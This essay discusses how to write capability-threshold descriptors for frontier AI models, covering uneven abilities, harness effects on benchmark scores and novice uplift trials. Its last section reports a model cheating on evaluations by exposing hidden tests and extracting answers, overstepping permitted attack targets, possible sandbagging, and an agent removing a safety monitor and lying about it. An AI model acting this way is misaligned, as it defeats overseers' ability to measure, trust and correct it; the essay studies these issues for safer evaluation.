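The drafts for High self-improvement and Critical cybersecurity use a method that testing bodies developed for people, but an AI model resembles a person less than the drafts suggest. Few panellists have worked with a borderline model, and a model's abilities are often more uneven than a person's. The same model can perform very differently when the software around it changes. Its danger may depend on who uses it, and a list of its abilities leaves out how it behaves. Better wording can partly fix each of these problems.

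### Few panellists have met a borderline model

Examiners have taught or supervised people like the borderline candidate, even though critics call her a fiction. A consultant who trains junior doctors may meet a few each year who barely pass. By contrast, nobody has worked with a model at a given capability threshold until the first one reaches it. The developer's staff use that model first, and outside panellists mostly see a public version whose refusals hide the relevant abilities.

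Experts can be badly wrong about such cases. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of a laboratory trial with forecasts by subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The forecasters expected 12% of novices to complete the core tasks with the internet alone, and 27% if they could also use language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Each group had fewer than 80 people, so chance could explain the error for the internet-only group, but not the much larger error for the group with language models.

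Panellists can compare a new model with real past models. METR made such a comparison in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had already concluded that small improvements on models like GPT-5-Thinking were unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through a model copying itself out of its developer's control. It then judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was such an improvement, with no critical change in its design, its training incentives or what it could act on.

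A threshold descriptor could name one model on each side of the threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its Critical cyber threshold and Astra above it. The descriptor could state that the weakest Critical model exploits flaws that Sol usually misses, but need not match Astra. Before judging other models, panellists should work with versions of both that rarely refuse, and read records of where each one failed.

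This repair assumes that models come in a stable order, so that a stronger one does better on nearly every task. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on six sets of questions in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*. For each set, they ranked six models by overall performance, collected 20 answers from each model to each question, and flagged questions on which weaker models beat stronger ones by more than chance would explain. In GPQA, a set of hard science questions, they flagged 48% to 58% of the questions, depending on which models they ranked. In MATH, a set of mathematics problems, they flagged only 4% to 8%.

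Some of the flagged questions had faulty content or scoring, so these figures overstate how often the models themselves break the order. On a set of school mathematics problems, Hu and colleagues flagged about 4% of questions when all six models came from one family, but 28% when they came from several. A panel should therefore be careful with a descriptor that uses an OpenAI model as the lower anchor and an Anthropic model as the upper one.

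A threshold may also lie beyond every existing model. The panel then has a lower anchor but no upper one, and has to imagine how models beyond the lower anchor would perform. Pachocki, for example, expects the next transformative abilities in a range of perplexity that none of the models he lists has reached. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that this range is an extrapolation, not the limit he wants developers to adopt.

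### Uneven ability

Panellists use experience to fill gaps in a description of a person. If a trainee can manage a difficult anaesthetic, they assume she can manage an easy one. The same assumption could fail for an AI. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks what to make of a hypothetical chess machine that beats a world champion and loses to an amateur. Calling it "good at chess" would mislead an employer, because the phrase would be true of some of its games and false of others.

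METR's measurements of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 show a milder version of this problem. METR reports time horizons on software tasks at both 50% and 80% success rates. On the original task suite in 2025, Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had recorded at that point. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* describes as about the same as older models'.

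GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon, 2 hours 42 minutes, but a slightly longer 80% horizon, 32 minutes. METR fits a curve in which each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by a constant. From these figures, the constant is about 1.5 for Opus 4.5 and 1.8 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the curves cross:

| Possible threshold | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
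| Completes 80% of 30-minute tasks | 79%, just below | 81%, just above |
| Completes 50% of four-hour tasks | 53%, above | 42%, below |

In the Rasch model, a candidate with more ability has a better chance on every question, so the stronger candidate is the same at any threshold. Which AI model counts as stronger, however, depends on the threshold. A panel that wanted a success rate of two out of three would credit Opus 4.5 with tasks of about an hour and a half, although its headline figure was nearly five hours.

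The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and a difference of five minutes at the 80% level could easily be noise. A flat curve may also have different causes. For example, the model may be careless on short tasks, or short and long tasks may call for different skills. One informal breakdown supports the second explanation, since Opus 4.5 completed about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours, many of them in cybersecurity, but about half of those lasting four to sixteen hours.

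Drafters can respond by writing several profiles of the weakest qualifying model. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, recommend that AI evaluators state what theory of ability their tests assume, and one of the theories they take from human testing fits this purpose. A cognitive diagnostic model treats ability as a list of skills that a person either has or lacks. If S_k is 1 when the examinee has skill k and 0 otherwise, and Q_k is 1 when a task calls for that skill, there are two ways to combine them:

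all skills required: η = Π_k S_k^(Q_k)

any one skill enough: η = 1 − Π_k (1 − S_k)^(Q_k)

If a task calls for three skills and a model has two of them, η is 0 under the first rule and 1 under the second. The theory also allows an examinee with η = 1 to fail at some "slip" rate and one with η = 0 to succeed at some "guess" rate. Because of slips, drafters can't conclude from one failure that a skill is missing.

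Even a simple rule can produce many borderline models. The draft for High self-improvement requires four of five kinds of research engineering, so it has five borderline models, each lacking a different kind of work. If it required any three of ten skills, there would be 120. No panel can picture that many, so drafters would have to group them or choose those that developers are likely to build.

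In the report by Zhou and colleagues, training models to reason at length raised their reasoning scores, but their knowledge scores depended mostly on their size. A developer could therefore approach a biological threshold with either a large model with extensive knowledge or a smaller one that reasons well about what it looks up. Both would be sensible profiles to start from.

However, a list of profiles covers only the combinations its drafters thought of. They could add a clause for "any other model that poses an equivalent danger", but a committee would then have to decide what "equivalent" means, which is the kind of judgement the descriptor was supposed to guide.

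### The same model with different equipment

A candidate may get different marks on an examination with and without a calculator, but examiners know what kind of person took both papers. It is harder to separate an AI model from its equipment. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness, the software that presents the games to a model and returns its moves, and 99.9% with another.

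ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of dropping the oldest parts. Both harnesses allow different levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

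| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the score depends heavily on reasoning effort, though Astra did better with none than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly matters. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness.

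OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew too long, so Sol had to work out each game repeatedly. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

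A reader who doesn't know about the harnesses will misjudge how far models have progressed. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. That gap is 92 points, but on the same harness it is 55, so about 37 points of the apparent progress came from the change of harness.

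Testing more often wouldn't remove this error. Classical test theory, as Jo and Wilson explain, treats a person's score as her true score plus a random error that averages out to zero over many tests. They propose adding terms for a model:

φ_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + ε_i

Here φ_i is the score on question i, θ_i is the underlying ability, and ε_i is random error. The other terms are shifts caused by the wording of the question (x_i), the model's settings (h) and the context around it (c). These shifts are systematic, so more runs don't remove them. If a harness lowers a model's score by 37 points, a thousand runs on that harness will give a very precise estimate that is 37 points too low.

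The obvious fix is to include the setup in the description. OpenAI partly does this in its summary of the Critical verdict on Astra, which applies to the model "with the right tools and access". A threshold descriptor would have to specify which tools and what access, and should also specify the harness, reasoning effort, computing budget, number of attempts and version of the test. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, the estimates for individual models changed, and METR (2026) attributed this mainly to the new tasks and to random variation.

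ARC Prize will now report results from both harnesses, because it thinks a common harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the provider's own harness shows how well each model can do with the features built for it. Safety assessors need both for similar reasons. They can use a fixed setup to compare a new model with its anchors, but should base the rating on the strongest setup they can build, since an attacker has no reason to use a harness that makes the model forget.

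Even the strongest setup available on the day of the test may soon be out of date. OpenAI published its gain for Sol weeks after METR and others had tested the model. The model may also make some of the equipment itself. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run its own code, the model wrote maze solvers, planners and small libraries for particular games. A descriptor could allow for later improvements by covering "any setup that a skilled team could build in three months", but assessors would then have to predict what such a team could build.

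### Uplift depends on the user and the baseline

Some thresholds describe what a model helps a person do, and specifying the model's setup leaves that person undefined. In the largest public test of this kind, the trial whose results the forecasters misjudged, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 people had only the internet.

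Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on laboratory tasks that together simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had no teachers or written protocols. Four people in the group with AI models (5.2%) and five in the group without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

This doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing that completion rates were low. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore have modestly reduced the chance of success, had no effect, or more than doubled it.

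OpenAI's High threshold for biology refers to "meaningful" assistance. If that meant doubling a novice's chance of success, the trial couldn't determine whether the models of 2025 had met it. By a standard formula, having an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group, about four times as many as the trial had. The participants also only roughly fit OpenAI's idea of a novice, which requires a basic relevant background. Half of them studied biological subjects, while 18% came from the humanities or other fields outside science and engineering.

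Participants differed greatly in how they used the models. Some hardly used them, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Using the models more did not predict success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to test this. These results support describing the person as carefully as the model. A profile should cover what the novice has studied, how much practice she has had with AI tools, and how long she can keep working.

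The trial also suggests a better kind of clause for the threshold model's descriptor. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them, all but the final step of one task. A descriptor that states which step a novice usually reaches with and without the model uses evidence from every participant, whereas one based only on final success relies on the handful who succeeded. Drafters would then have to decide which steps matter for danger, because getting further through a protocol that still fails may harm nobody.

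The baseline is harder to repair. OpenAI fixes it at 2021 for novices and 2024 for its own researchers. Suppose that each new model makes novices 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the previous one did:

| Model | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Second | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Third | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Fourth | 1.3 | 2.9 |

If the threshold is a doubling, the third model crosses it under the fixed baseline. The best argument for a fixed date is that no model would ever cross the threshold under a moving baseline, however dangerous the whole series became.

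Over time, though, a fixed baseline becomes less informative about a company's newest model. After the third model, every successor is High, and eventually so is any cheap model that a rival gives away. The rating still shows how much the tools have improved since 2021, but not what a particular release adds. If the third model is already free to everyone, restricting the fourth prevents only the last 1.3-fold increase. A developer might conclude that its safeguards achieve little, and if every developer reasoned this way, nobody would restrict anything. If developers reported both comparisons, they could use the fixed baseline for the rating and current tools to estimate what the safeguards achieve.

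A fixed baseline also becomes harder to reproduce. Only four years after 2021, Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the control group's devices and network, including the AI summaries in search engines, and four of the 76 participants in that group still reported occasional use. A novice in 2030 may be worse than earlier novices at searching without a chatbot because she learned to study with one, or a chatbot may already have taught her much of what she needs. Either change could alter the measured uplift even if the model stayed the same.

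The draft for High self-improvement has the same weakness, because it would rely on timing engineers who work with 2024 tools. An engineer who has not worked that way for four years will be slow, which will make the model look more useful than it is. Companies could reduce the problem by timing many tasks now and keeping the tasks and times secret, but those tasks would gradually stop resembling researchers' work.

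### What a model does with its abilities

The Canadian description of the minimally competent candidate includes professionalism and knowledge of one's own limits as well as medical skill. The draft descriptions of the threshold model cover only ability. They don't address whether the model stays within its instructions, and they assume that it tries to pass its tests honestly.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating if it raises its score by exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it had to pass. In another, Sol extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored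 the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

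The scoring rule also affects the anchors, because it changes how the model ranks against its predecessors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule. If the cheating attempts count as successes, Sol's horizon is nearly seven working weeks or longer. The critics of OpenAI's red line want developers to halt at two months, so Sol is either far below that limit or possibly past it, depending on the scoring rule.

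METR had to rely on other evidence, including benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That judgment seems reasonable, but this approach would be most dangerous for a model that departed sharply from the trend. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve the report. METR understood their review to concern confidential information, and did not change its conclusions.

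Drafters can improve the descriptor by stating how to score cheating, and the right rule depends on the danger being assessed. For a threshold on research ability, a stolen answer isn't evidence that the model can do an engineer's work, so it should count as a failure to avoid overstating the model's ability. For a cyber threshold, breaking into a hidden part of the test is evidence of the skill being assessed, so scoring it as a failure would hide a dangerous ability.

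Testers can see cheating when they look for it, but a model might also deliberately underperform, which developers call sandbagging. Its low score would then look like a lack of ability. A descriptor cannot detect sandbagging, however it is worded. OpenAI lists it as an area for further research and has not set a threshold for it. Testers can look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning, and METR was able to read Sol's. METR approved of OpenAI's policy of not training models to change that reasoning, because such training could teach them to hide their intentions.

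A separate description of conduct could cover what a model tends to do when it isn't holding back. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, Sol did so 48% of the time. Astra, the more capable model, never did. Overstepping can therefore fall as ability rises, and a ranking by ability alone would not have shown this improvement.

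The perfect score should be treated with caution because it comes from OpenAI's own test of one kind of misconduct. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). METR had warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misconduct could be a bad sign. Sol's faults were fairly open, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones, but a later model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testing before release can't settle whether a model misbehaves less or hides its misconduct better, because outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

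Good conduct should not offset dangerous ability in the threshold itself. When the danger is misuse, the attacker decides what the model does, and a thief who copies the model may be able to train away its good habits. Conduct matters as much as ability when the danger is that the model acts on its own, and a panel would then need to describe both. Drafters could ask how often a borderline model exceeds its instructions on tasks it can't complete honestly, and how often it gives a false account of its work. Their description would still cover only how the model behaves when its testers are watching.
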